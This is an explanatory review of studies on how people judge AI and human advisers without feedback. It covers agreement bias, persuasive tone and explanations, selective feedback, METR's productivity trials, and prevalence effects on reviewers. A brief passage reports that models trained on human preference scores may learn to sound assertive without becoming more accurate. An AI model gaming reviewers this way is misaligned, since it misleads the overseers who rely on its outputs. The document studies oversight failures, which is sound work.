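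The third adviser shares many of the participant's mistakes. Participants were right about 70% of the time before hearing any advice, so her agreement should have made them very slightly less confident.

Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. With feedback, accuracy affected ratings more than agreement did, but participants still gave some extra credit for agreement. Even without feedback, participants changed their answers somewhat more in response to accurate advisers than inaccurate ones (p = 0.05), although agreement mattered more. Pescetelli and Yeung attribute the accurate advisers' greater influence to participants' confidence, since these advisers agreed more often when participants were right, which is also when people tend to feel surer.

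Pescetelli and Yeung tested the role of confidence directly in a third experiment, analysing data from 48 people. The three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but on different items. When participants were right, one adviser agreed most often if they felt sure, another if they felt unsure, and the third equally often either way. Participants without feedback put the most trust in the adviser who supported their confident judgments. Those with feedback trusted that adviser least and preferred the one who supported them when they were unsure, whose advice was also the most informative.

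These results only partly fit the heuristic. Without feedback, the difference in trust between those two advisers could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). The heuristic also predicts the least trust in the adviser who agreed when participants were unsure, but they gave their lowest ratings to the one whose agreement did not depend on their confidence.

The updating rule shows how far shared errors could mislead a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer is right in 70% of their verdicts but feels 95% sure of each one. An AI that is always right will contradict 30% of these verdicts, and the reviewer's trust in it will settle around 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68%. An AI that makes exactly the same mistakes as the reviewer will always agree, so trust in it will settle at 95%, even though it is 70% accurate.

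Even a perfectly calibrated reviewer would rank the two AIs in the wrong order. If the reviewer felt 70% sure of every verdict, matching their actual accuracy, they would estimate that the perfect AI is 58% accurate and that the one that shares their mistakes is 70% accurate.

The same thing can happen in groups. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated a population in which half the members leaned towards one answer and half towards the other, and the two halves were equally accurate overall. When members rarely received feedback and the evidence was weak, they came to trust people who shared their bias more than people with the opposite one. More frequent feedback reduced the difference. Reviewers on a team could likewise come to trust colleagues who share their biases and are therefore least likely to catch their mistakes.

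The heuristic would also explain why the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned so little about the AI assistant without feedback. The assistant contradicted their confident answers equally often regardless of its record, so students who judged it by how often it agreed with those answers should have trusted it about equally in every group.

### Implausible answers

Numerical answers give reviewers another clue, because an answer that is far off can look implausible. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had people estimate the dates of historical events and gave them advice of varying quality. Even without feedback, people could give less weight to poor advisers, apparently because some of those advisers' estimates were implausible. Someone who has forgotten when the French Revolution began may still reject 1650 but find 1780 plausible.

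Plausibility is therefore a good way to spot advisers who make wild errors, if the person roughly knows the possible range. It doesn't expose errors within that range. A reviewer can reject an invented citation to a journal that didn't exist in the stated year, but one with a familiar journal, a likely author and a sensible date will pass. A reviewer with a mistaken idea of what is plausible will also reject correct answers and think less of the AI for giving them.

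### Agreement with a machine-learning model

The advisers in these experiments were presented as people. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether agreement has the same effect when the adviser is a machine-learning model. In the first experiment, 301 people recruited online made 30 predictions about real speed-dating events. For each one, they read a profile with 22 pieces of information, such as ages, preferences and ratings of the date, and predicted whether the person wanted to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. They never learned whether they or the model had been right.

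The first 20 profiles were ones on which people in a pilot study had been confident and had mostly made the same prediction. That majority prediction was right on 14 profiles and wrong on six. Lu and Yin randomly assigned each participant to one of three models, whose predictions they had chosen so that all three were 70% accurate but agreed with the majority to different degrees:

| Model's agreement with the majority | Right where the majority was right | Right where the majority was wrong | Total right |
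|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| 70% | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| 40% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 20 |

The first model made all six of the majority's mistakes, so it could not help a typical participant correct any of them. The last model was right on all six, but wrong on six other profiles that most people had judged correctly.

People in the pilot study had been unsure about the remaining 10 profiles, and on these the three models made identical predictions. Even so, when participants disagreed with the model that had always agreed with the majority, they switched to its answer more often than participants with the model that had agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. Switching increased with how often the model had agreed with the majority, both on profiles where the model was right and on those where it was wrong. Participants also guessed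 that the models that had agreed more often had been more accurate, and rated them as more competent and reliable.

These participants had judged the model on items they felt sure about and then followed it on items they felt unsure about. A reviewer who does the same will trust the AI most where they are least able to notice its mistakes. Even if the reviewer's confident verdicts are usually right, this approach works only if the AI is about as accurate on hard items as on easy ones.

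In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 profiles. Depending on the group, the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them, and had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80%. Participants relied more on the more accurate models, and earlier agreement no longer had a detectable overall effect. People who learned that their model was 80% accurate relied on it slightly more when it had often disagreed with them, although this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these people may have begun to doubt their own predictions.

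A single overall accuracy figure was therefore enough to change how people used the model, without feedback on individual predictions. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, people told that an AI was about 76% accurate behaved much like people told nothing. The two results are compatible because Lu and Yin compared people who learned that a model was poor with people who learned that it was good. They also revealed the figure after participants had worked with the model, when it may have been more meaningful.

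### Agreement can raise confidence without changing reliance

A reviewer who sees an AI agree with them may also become more confident in their own judgment. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this in an experiment where people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. (Homophily is the tendency to favour people similar to oneself.) The 493 participants in the analysis made 15 predictions in each of two phases and could revise each one after seeing an algorithm's estimate.

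In ten of the first 15 cases, which were hard, two similarly accurate algorithms disagreed, so the researchers could choose whether to show each participant an answer that matched their own or one that contradicted it. The answer shown matched the participant's own on nine of the ten hard cases for some participants, on five for others, and on one for the rest. About half the participants learned after each case whether the defendant had been rearrested.

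Fogliato and colleagues had participants rate their confidence in their predictive ability on a five-point scale. Among participants who did not learn the outcomes, those who had seen agreement on five hard cases rated their confidence 0.38 points higher than those who had seen it on one. Agreement on nine cases added about another 0.17 points, but this increase was only marginally significant. Among participants who learned the outcomes, they found no effect of agreement on confidence.

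The researchers had arranged for the algorithm to agree with participants, so its agreement was no evidence that a participant was good at the task. On the hard cases, participants' predictions were right only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Yet they became more confident when the algorithm agreed with them, unless they could see the outcomes. However, the analysis was exploratory, and a five-point rating cannot show whether anyone became overconfident. More than 40% of the people recruited failed attention checks, so the remaining participants may not be typical.

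Agreement had little effect on reliance in this experiment, which appears to contradict Lu and Yin. Without feedback, participants who had seen a medium level of agreement relied on the algorithm somewhat more than those who had seen little, but a high level did not increase reliance further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may not judge algorithms by similarity in the way they judge other people. The choice of cases may also explain the difference, because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people tended to be unsure, while Lu and Yin varied it on cases where people were confident. Under the agreement-in-confidence heuristic, an adviser's agreement has almost no importance when a person is barely more than 50% confident. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Fogliato and colleagues showed participants the algorithm's probabilities and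 told them it was well calibrated, so participants had other grounds for trusting it.

### How an output is written

Reviewers may also judge an answer by its fluency, length and tone, and by whether it includes an explanation. These can be reasonable clues with human authors, because people who understand a subject often find it easier to write about it clearly and explain their reasoning. But a language model can write fluently about something it has got wrong, and it can justify a false answer in detail as easily as a true one.

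In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. When people saw the model's usual explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when those answers were no more accurate.

The researchers also reworded the explanations so that they sounded unsure when the model's internal confidence was low. People's estimates then came closer to the model's actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Tone can therefore be a useful signal, but only if someone has made sure it corresponds to accuracy.

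Explanations can have a similar drawback. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. Participants relied more on the model when it explained its answers, whether or not the answers were correct. An explanation may help reviewers find a mistake if they can check its steps, but otherwise it mainly makes the answer more persuasive. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that conversations with an AI were more persuasive than one-line hints.

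An assertive tone can also make errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Assertive text appeared more factually accurate to the crowdworkers than it was. Raters' overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. If developers train models on those scores, the models may learn to sound more certain without becoming more accurate.

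The effect of tone is not specific to AI. In the first experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, whether an adviser said "I'm sure" or "I think" affected participants' answers more than the adviser's accuracy did. Relying on tone was reasonable with the well-calibrated advisers, who were always right when they were sure, but the other advisers were no more accurate when they said "I'm sure." Participants with feedback gave less weight to certainty from these advisers than from the well-calibrated ones. Participants without feedback showed a similar tendency, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Pescetelli and Yeung also describe a 2013 study by Sah, Moore and MacCoun, in which people without feedback were influenced more by confident advisers, whether or not those advisers were accurate. When feedback was easy to get, confident but incorrect advice damaged an adviser's reputation.

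Reviewers who treat polished writing as a sign of accuracy may also reject a correct answer because it is awkward or hesitant. With no ground truth to check against, they will probably count this as an error they caught.

### Errors that reviewers can prove

Some checks give reviewers evidence about whether an output is correct. If a summary gives two different dates for the same event, at least one must be wrong. If code crashes on an input it should handle, the code has a fault. A reviewer who attended a meeting can recognise a false statement about who was there.

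People use contradictions to judge answers when they notice them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants relied less on the model's wrong answers when its explanations were inconsistent, and also when it provided sources, which give a reader something to check the answer against.

These checks differ in how much they depend on the reviewer. Contradictions and crashes don't depend on what the reviewer believes about the event or the code. But a claim that the reviewer "knows" to be false may still be true, because people are often wrong about things they feel sure of, as Jones and colleagues' participants were. A reviewer who rejects every claim that conflicts with a firm belief will reject some true ones.

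Even reliable checks can reveal errors without proving that an output is correct. A contradiction proves there is an error, but a summary can be consistent and still false throughout. Code that runs without crashing may return the wrong result. Tests can catch some wrong results, but somebody has to specify the right ones and think of the cases where the code might fail. If the reviewer's test is based on the same misunderstanding as the code, the code will pass.

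Reviewers can draw the wrong conclusion from passed checks if they forget how much the checks miss. Suppose an AI produces 20 faulty outputs in every 100 on each of two topics. The reviewer knows the first topic well and can prove half the faults there, but can prove only one in ten on the second.

| | Familiar topic | Unfamiliar topic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs in 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Faults the reviewer can prove | 10 | 2 |
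| Faults remaining in accepted outputs | 10 of 90 (11%) | 18 of 98 (18%) |
| Apparent error rate | 10% | 2% |

In the reviewer's own record, the AI appears five times as reliable on the unfamiliar topic. If they therefore check those outputs less carefully, they will reduce their effort where more errors are getting through. More reviewing will not correct this impression, because the apparent error rate will stay at about 2% however many outputs they see. To correct it, the reviewer would have to know what share of faults they miss, which they could learn only from faults that somebody else had identified.

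Some experimental evidence suggests that people are worse at detecting errors when they know less. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who started out unsure were almost as easily persuaded of a falsehood as of the truth. Pescetelli and Yeung found a similar result in simulations of people judging advisers. Without feedback, simulated people who were poor at the task could barely tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, because their own answers were too unreliable to check the advice against.

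People who feel unsure may also fail to act on the warnings they notice. In their third experiment, Lu and Yin varied whether participants agreed and disagreed with a model on profiles they felt sure or unsure about. When participants had agreed with the model mainly on profiles they felt sure about, disagreeing with it on such profiles reduced their later reliance on it. These disagreements made no detectable difference when participants had agreed with the model mainly on profiles they felt unsure about. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know.

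This last finding is less secure than the study's other findings. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only 308 of the 402 participants, leaving out those who had agreed with it most. Excluding people based on their answers can create differences between groups that random assignment had made comparable.

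## Does long experience make up for missing feedback?

Years of reviewing might teach professionals something about their own accuracy that a short experiment cannot. There is no long-term evidence on reviewers of AI outputs, but researchers have studied other occupations, some of which offer much better feedback than others.

Experienced people tend to be well calibrated in occupations where they soon find out whether they were right. Experience adds little to people's accuracy in occupations where they rarely find out, though it can make them more confident.

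### Forecasters, clinicians and police officers

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous uses data from Murphy and Winkler (1984) to plot forecasts of rain against what happened, and finds the forecasters almost perfectly calibrated. He adds that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence, and that all three groups get regular feedback.

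Gideon Keren (1987) had bridge players state the probability that a contract would succeed. The experts' probabilities closely matched the results, but amateurs were overconfident. Amateurs also learn the result of every hand, so quick feedback cannot fully explain the experts' better calibration.

Still, forecasters and bridge players have unusually good conditions for learning. They see the result within minutes or days, and it is hard to dispute. They also see it whatever they predicted, so a forecaster who predicted a dry day still finds out if it rained.

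Doctors did much worse in a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, which Plous plots on the same graph. They substantially overestimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia. Some of this may have been caution, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

Clinical psychologists often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Spengler and colleagues (2009) combined 75 studies of judgments about mental health and similar questions, and found that clinicians with more training or experience were about an eighth of a standard deviation more accurate. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average experienced clinician is more accurate than about 55% of inexperienced ones. If experience made no difference, that figure would be 50%.

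That meta-analysis measured accuracy rather than calibration. Oskamp's study of the Joseph Kidd case also measured confidence. The ratings of its eight clinical psychologists did not differ significantly from those of its 24 students, and by the end more than 90% of all participants were overconfident. But eight psychologists are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience.

Similarly, a police officer who believes a liar usually doesn't find out. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined studies in which people judged whether somebody was lying. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, and people whose jobs involve detecting lies did no better than others. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) had police investigators and students judge true and false confessions by prison inmates. The investigators were less accurate than the students but more confident.

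These comparisons are not experiments. Predicting tomorrow's rain may be easier than spotting a lie. Forecasters also have computer models and state probabilities every working day, which few doctors or police officers do.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were often good. They agreed on two conditions:

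- The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what will happen.
- The person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

They also agreed that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it meets these conditions.

Reviewing AI outputs may satisfy the first condition, at least for a while. A particular model may often invent citations or mishandle dates, and a reviewer could in principle learn to look for these errors. But the common errors may change when an employer switches to a new model. The second condition fails whenever nobody tells reviewers which of their verdicts were right.

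The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is a doctor in the early twentieth century who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations. His predictions kept coming true, probably because he was infecting the patients himself, and more experience of this kind could only have made him more confident in his ability.

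A reviewer's verdicts can also affect the evidence the reviewer later sees. Suppose a reviewer rejects sound code, a colleague rewrites it, and the new version works. The reviewer may take this as proof that the rejection was right, although the original would have worked too.

### Nobody follows up the rejected outputs

Even accurate feedback can mislead people if it covers only some of their decisions. Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth explained this in a 1978 paper on why people stay confident in poor judgment. An employer sees how well the people they hired perform, but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If most applicants would have been good employees, most of the people hired will probably be good even if the employer chose badly.

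The same applies to a reviewer who gets feedback only on the outputs they accept. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are sound, and three reviewers each accept 800 of the 1,000. One accepts at random, one is skilled, and one is as wrong as possible, rejecting only sound outputs.

| | Random | Skilled | As wrong as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs accepted | 720 | 780 | 700 |
| Faulty outputs accepted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
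| Share of accepted outputs that succeed | 90% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Sound outputs rejected | 180 | 120 | 200 |
| Faulty outputs rejected | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 74% | 86% | 70% |

The random reviewer has no skill, yet 90% of the outputs they accept succeed, because 90% of all outputs are sound. Even the worst possible reviewer has a success rate of 87.5%. After years of reviewing, either could have a record of decisions that appear good.

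The random reviewer can't tell that a 90% success rate shows no skill without knowing that 90% of all outputs are sound. They can't learn this from the accepted outputs alone, because a skilled reviewer working with a worse AI could have the same success rate.

Selective feedback also distorts calibration. If the random reviewer states 90% confidence in every verdict, the outcomes they see will match it exactly. But only 10% of their rejections are right, so across all verdicts they are overconfident by 16 points.

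In practice, reviewers don't hear about every fault they let through. If they learn of only a quarter of the faults in accepted outputs, the random reviewer hears of 20 failures in 800, an apparent success rate of 97.5%, which equals the skilled reviewer's true rate. Following up a random sample of both accepted and rejected outputs would remove the distortion.

### Frequent users can recognise AI writing

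The strongest evidence that experience can replace feedback comes from a study of people who use language models for writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether articles were written by a person or an AI. Each of the five batches contained 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 AI-written articles with the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons. Nobody told them which articles they had misjudged.

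| First batch of 60 articles | Little or no use of AI for writing (4 people) | Frequent use of AI for writing (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 52% | 3% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The inexperienced group did little better than chance but felt almost as confident as the experts. They had theories about AI writing, for example that any fancy word was a sign of it, but many of their theories were wrong. One member of the group used language models every day, though not for writing, so frequent contact with AI was not enough by itself.

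Only the five experts judged the other four batches. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. Among the automatic detectors in the study, only the commercial detector Pangram matched them. Individually, they were less consistent:

| AI articles recognised | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to avoid AI habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
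| Expert 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Expert 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| Expert 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

This is an impressive result, but experience alone did not produce it, because Russell and colleagues used an answer key to choose the experts. One expert was an outstanding performer among their first five recruits. To find similar people, they recruited ten others who often used language models and had worked as writers or editors. Five of the ten failed a test of five hard articles, and another got less than 90% of the first batch right, which left four.

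Some of those who failed may have been good at the task, since a person with an 80% chance of judging each hard article correctly would fail the short test about a quarter of the time. But an employer who hired frequent users without testing them should expect a less accurate team than these five. The selection does not explain the results on the last four batches, because the experts judged those 240 articles after they had qualified.

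The experts probably also had plenty of ground truth before the study began. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that ChatGPT wrote it, and an editor usually knows when a person wrote a text. Over months or years, the experts would have seen many examples of both kinds and known which was which. The study did not test this explanation, and the results for Claude give it only mixed support. Expert 2, who had never used Claude, recognised fewer of its articles and mistook 30% of the human articles in that batch for AI. Three other experts hadn't used Claude either, but they recognised nearly all of its articles.

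Reviewers who check whether outputs are correct seldom have labelled examples to learn from.

Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, a cue that failed when o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, began to write more informally. With no feedback to correct them, Expert 3 missed all 30 AI articles in the final batch. The majority vote remained accurate because the other experts relied on different clues and rarely made the same mistake.

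Recognising a style also differs from judging whether a statement is true. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. A model repeats such habits across thousands of texts on every subject, so people can learn them from any of those texts. But a false date in a summary looks like a correct one. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, and it did not seem to be an important clue for their experts.

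This result is good evidence that people can learn to recognize visible, recurring features of AI outputs from labelled examples. Some faults are like this, such as a coding mistake that a model makes repeatedly. A reviewer could become good at catching these faults once somebody had confirmed enough examples.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Software developers get plenty of feedback on whether their code runs but much less on whether AI saves them time, because they never see how long the same task would have taken without it.

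METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in a randomised trial of 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. For those tasks, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

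| | Effect of AI on the time tasks take |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers' estimate barely changed after they finished the work, and their final estimate was off by 39 points. The measurement is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but even a 2% increase contradicts their belief that they had saved time.

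They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. They also didn't trust the AI blindly, since they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

The developers recorded how long every task took, so they had part of the evidence themselves. But each completed only about 15 tasks, some lasting minutes and others hours, and a 19% difference is hard to notice in so small and varied a set. Researchers detected it by randomising the tasks and comparing them across the whole group.

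The slowdown itself is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) describes a second trial with newer tools. For ten developers from the original trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. The true benefit is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

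If the 18% is right, the original developers now save about as much time as they wrongly believed they were saving in early 2025. Their belief would have become true because the tools improved, without anyone learning to judge them better.

A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives further evidence that the tools have improved. Participants using the model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Every participant had AI, so the experiment didn't measure how much time AI saves compared with working without it.

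Later surveys still find large self-reported gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, who had used AI for programming for an average of 19 months, how much faster it made them. They reported a median speedup of three times. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in the value of their work, which may mean that they use the tools better or that they overestimate the gains more. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. METR found that people's answers to different questions were mostly consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

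METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and had corrected their estimates. If so, reading one measured comparison improved their estimates more than daily use of the tools had improved other people's. But METR's staff may have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI.

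An even larger self-reported gain appears alongside METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a company does not speed up 12-fold when each employee does, so the gap between them does not measure overconfidence. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff had answered with little thought, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

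### Knowing about AI and knowing how well you did

People can also misjudge the accuracy of work they do with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

On average, participants expected to solve about 16 of the 20 problems. Afterwards they thought they had solved 16.5, but they had solved 13, which made them overconfident by about 18 percentage points. Working through the problems had not lowered their estimates. Their average estimate afterwards was higher than the best individual score, which was 16.

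Participants seemed to benefit from ChatGPT, scoring about three points higher than people in an earlier study who had solved the same problems without AI. Without AI, the weakest performers typically overestimate themselves the most, but Fernandes and colleagues, using a statistical model, found no such pattern among ChatGPT users. Even the top scorers, who got 16 right, thought on average that they had got 17.7.

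Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of AI therefore may not know their own limits. But the study measured only knowledge of how AI works, not long experience checking its outputs, and it cannot show that technical knowledge caused the overconfidence.

The first experiment had no group working without AI, so its comparison with unaided people relies on the earlier study. Fernandes and colleagues later found the same overestimation in a second experiment. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes participants who worked without AI and says the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment.

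People who use AI do not always overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test and, on average, scored higher than they had predicted. The group without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions and a group with ordinary AI help by 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in resolution either.

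## What changes over a long run of uncorrected reviews?

Reviewers can learn from experience how accurate they are only if their accuracy stays the same for long enough, and over months of reviewing it may not. They can change their standard for what counts as a fault, or pay less attention to each output. The outputs may also change if the developer trains its model on the reviewers' verdicts. Any of these changes can lower accuracy without lowering confidence. Few studies of these changes have measured confidence, so their effects on calibration are mostly inferred.

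### When faults become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. The students got no feedback on their answers. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students, this share then fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple.

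The other students saw the same share of blue dots throughout, and they judged the last 200 dots just as they had judged the first 200. Making hundreds of uncorrected judgments did not shift students' standards unless the share of blue dots also changed.

The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue. The effect also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening. In the study most like reviewing AI outputs, people judged written proposals for scientific research, and they rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones after unethical proposals became rare.

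Earlier research on visual search seems to have found the opposite. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans and colleagues in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common.

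One kind of target can be much rarer than targets overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer may see faults every day but almost never see a particular kind, such as a reversed minus sign.

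### Feedback affects which way the standard moves

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Its first analysis covered 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both cases, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People became more reluctant to call a dot blue when they received feedback, and more willing when they did not. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

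Lyu and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to whatever information they have. Without feedback, they know only their own answers. They notice that they keep saying "not blue", suspect that they have become too reluctant to say "blue", and compensate. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often.

A second experiment, in which 48 people judged shapes, partly replicated this. People who started without feedback again became more willing to report the rare shape. But those who had just finished a round with feedback kept the reluctance they had learned in that round.

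Later studies support the effect of feedback but make the shift without feedback look less reliable. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested 25 novices and 21 medical laboratory professionals on images of white blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report cancer when the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals shifted less. Neither group changed significantly without feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people without feedback became slightly more willing to report disease as it became rarer, but this could be due to chance.

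Two recent studies of visual search also had mixed results. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had 98 people look for a letter T among Ls without feedback. They raised more false alarms when Ts were rare, but their miss rate did not reliably change. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, searchers were 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and the shift was about one standard deviation larger with feedback after every trial. These figures imply that searchers without feedback also became more reluctant, but less so. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

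Beliefs about prevalence may explain some of the disagreement. The 2025 paper on blood cells describes earlier experiments in which people who knew that targets were rare became reluctant to report them, even without feedback. People can also keep a standard after the conditions that led to it have changed. Some participants in the blood-cell experiment finished a round with feedback in which only 20% of cells were cancerous. In the next round, half the cells were cancerous and feedback had stopped, but these participants remained just as reluctant to report cancer and showed no sign of adjusting over 120 images.

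### What this could mean for reviewers

None of these experiments used AI outputs, so applying their results to reviewers is an inference. Suppose a developer improves a model so that 5% of its outputs are faulty instead of 50%. Reviewers who don't know this may start to reject outputs for flaws they used to tolerate, such as a slightly clumsy sentence. Reviewers who have heard that the new model rarely errs may become reluctant to reject anything and miss more faults. The task probably matters as well, since judging whether a reply is polite enough is like judging whether a dot is blue, while looking for one invented citation in a long report is more like searching luggage.

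Signal detection theory helps to show what each change would do to calibration. It separates the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, called d′ ("d-prime"), from the readiness to report a fault, called the criterion, *c*:

d′ = z(share of faulty outputs rejected) − z(share of sound outputs rejected)

*c* = −½ × [z(share of faulty outputs rejected) + z(share of sound outputs rejected)]

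The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A positive *c* means that the reviewer is reluctant to reject, and a negative *c* means that they are quick to. A reviewer with d′ = 2 and *c* = 0 rejects 84% of faulty outputs and 16% of sound ones. The table shows 10,000 verdicts by this reviewer before and after faults become rare, with the criterion staying the same or moving by 0.5 in either direction:

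| | Half faulty, *c* = 0 | 5% faulty, *c* = 0 | 5% faulty, readier to reject (*c* = −0.5) | 5% faulty, more reluctant (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected | 4,207 of 5,000 | 421 of 500 | 467 of 500 | 346 of 500 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 793 of 5,000 | 1,507 of 9,500 | 2,931 of 9,500 | 635 of 9,500 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 84% | 22% | 14% | 35% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 84% | 84% | 70% | 92% |

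If the reviewer always states 84% confidence, they start out perfectly calibrated. When faults become rare and the reviewer keeps the same standard, they are still right 84% of the time overall, but only 22% of their rejections are right, so their confidence in rejections is far too high.

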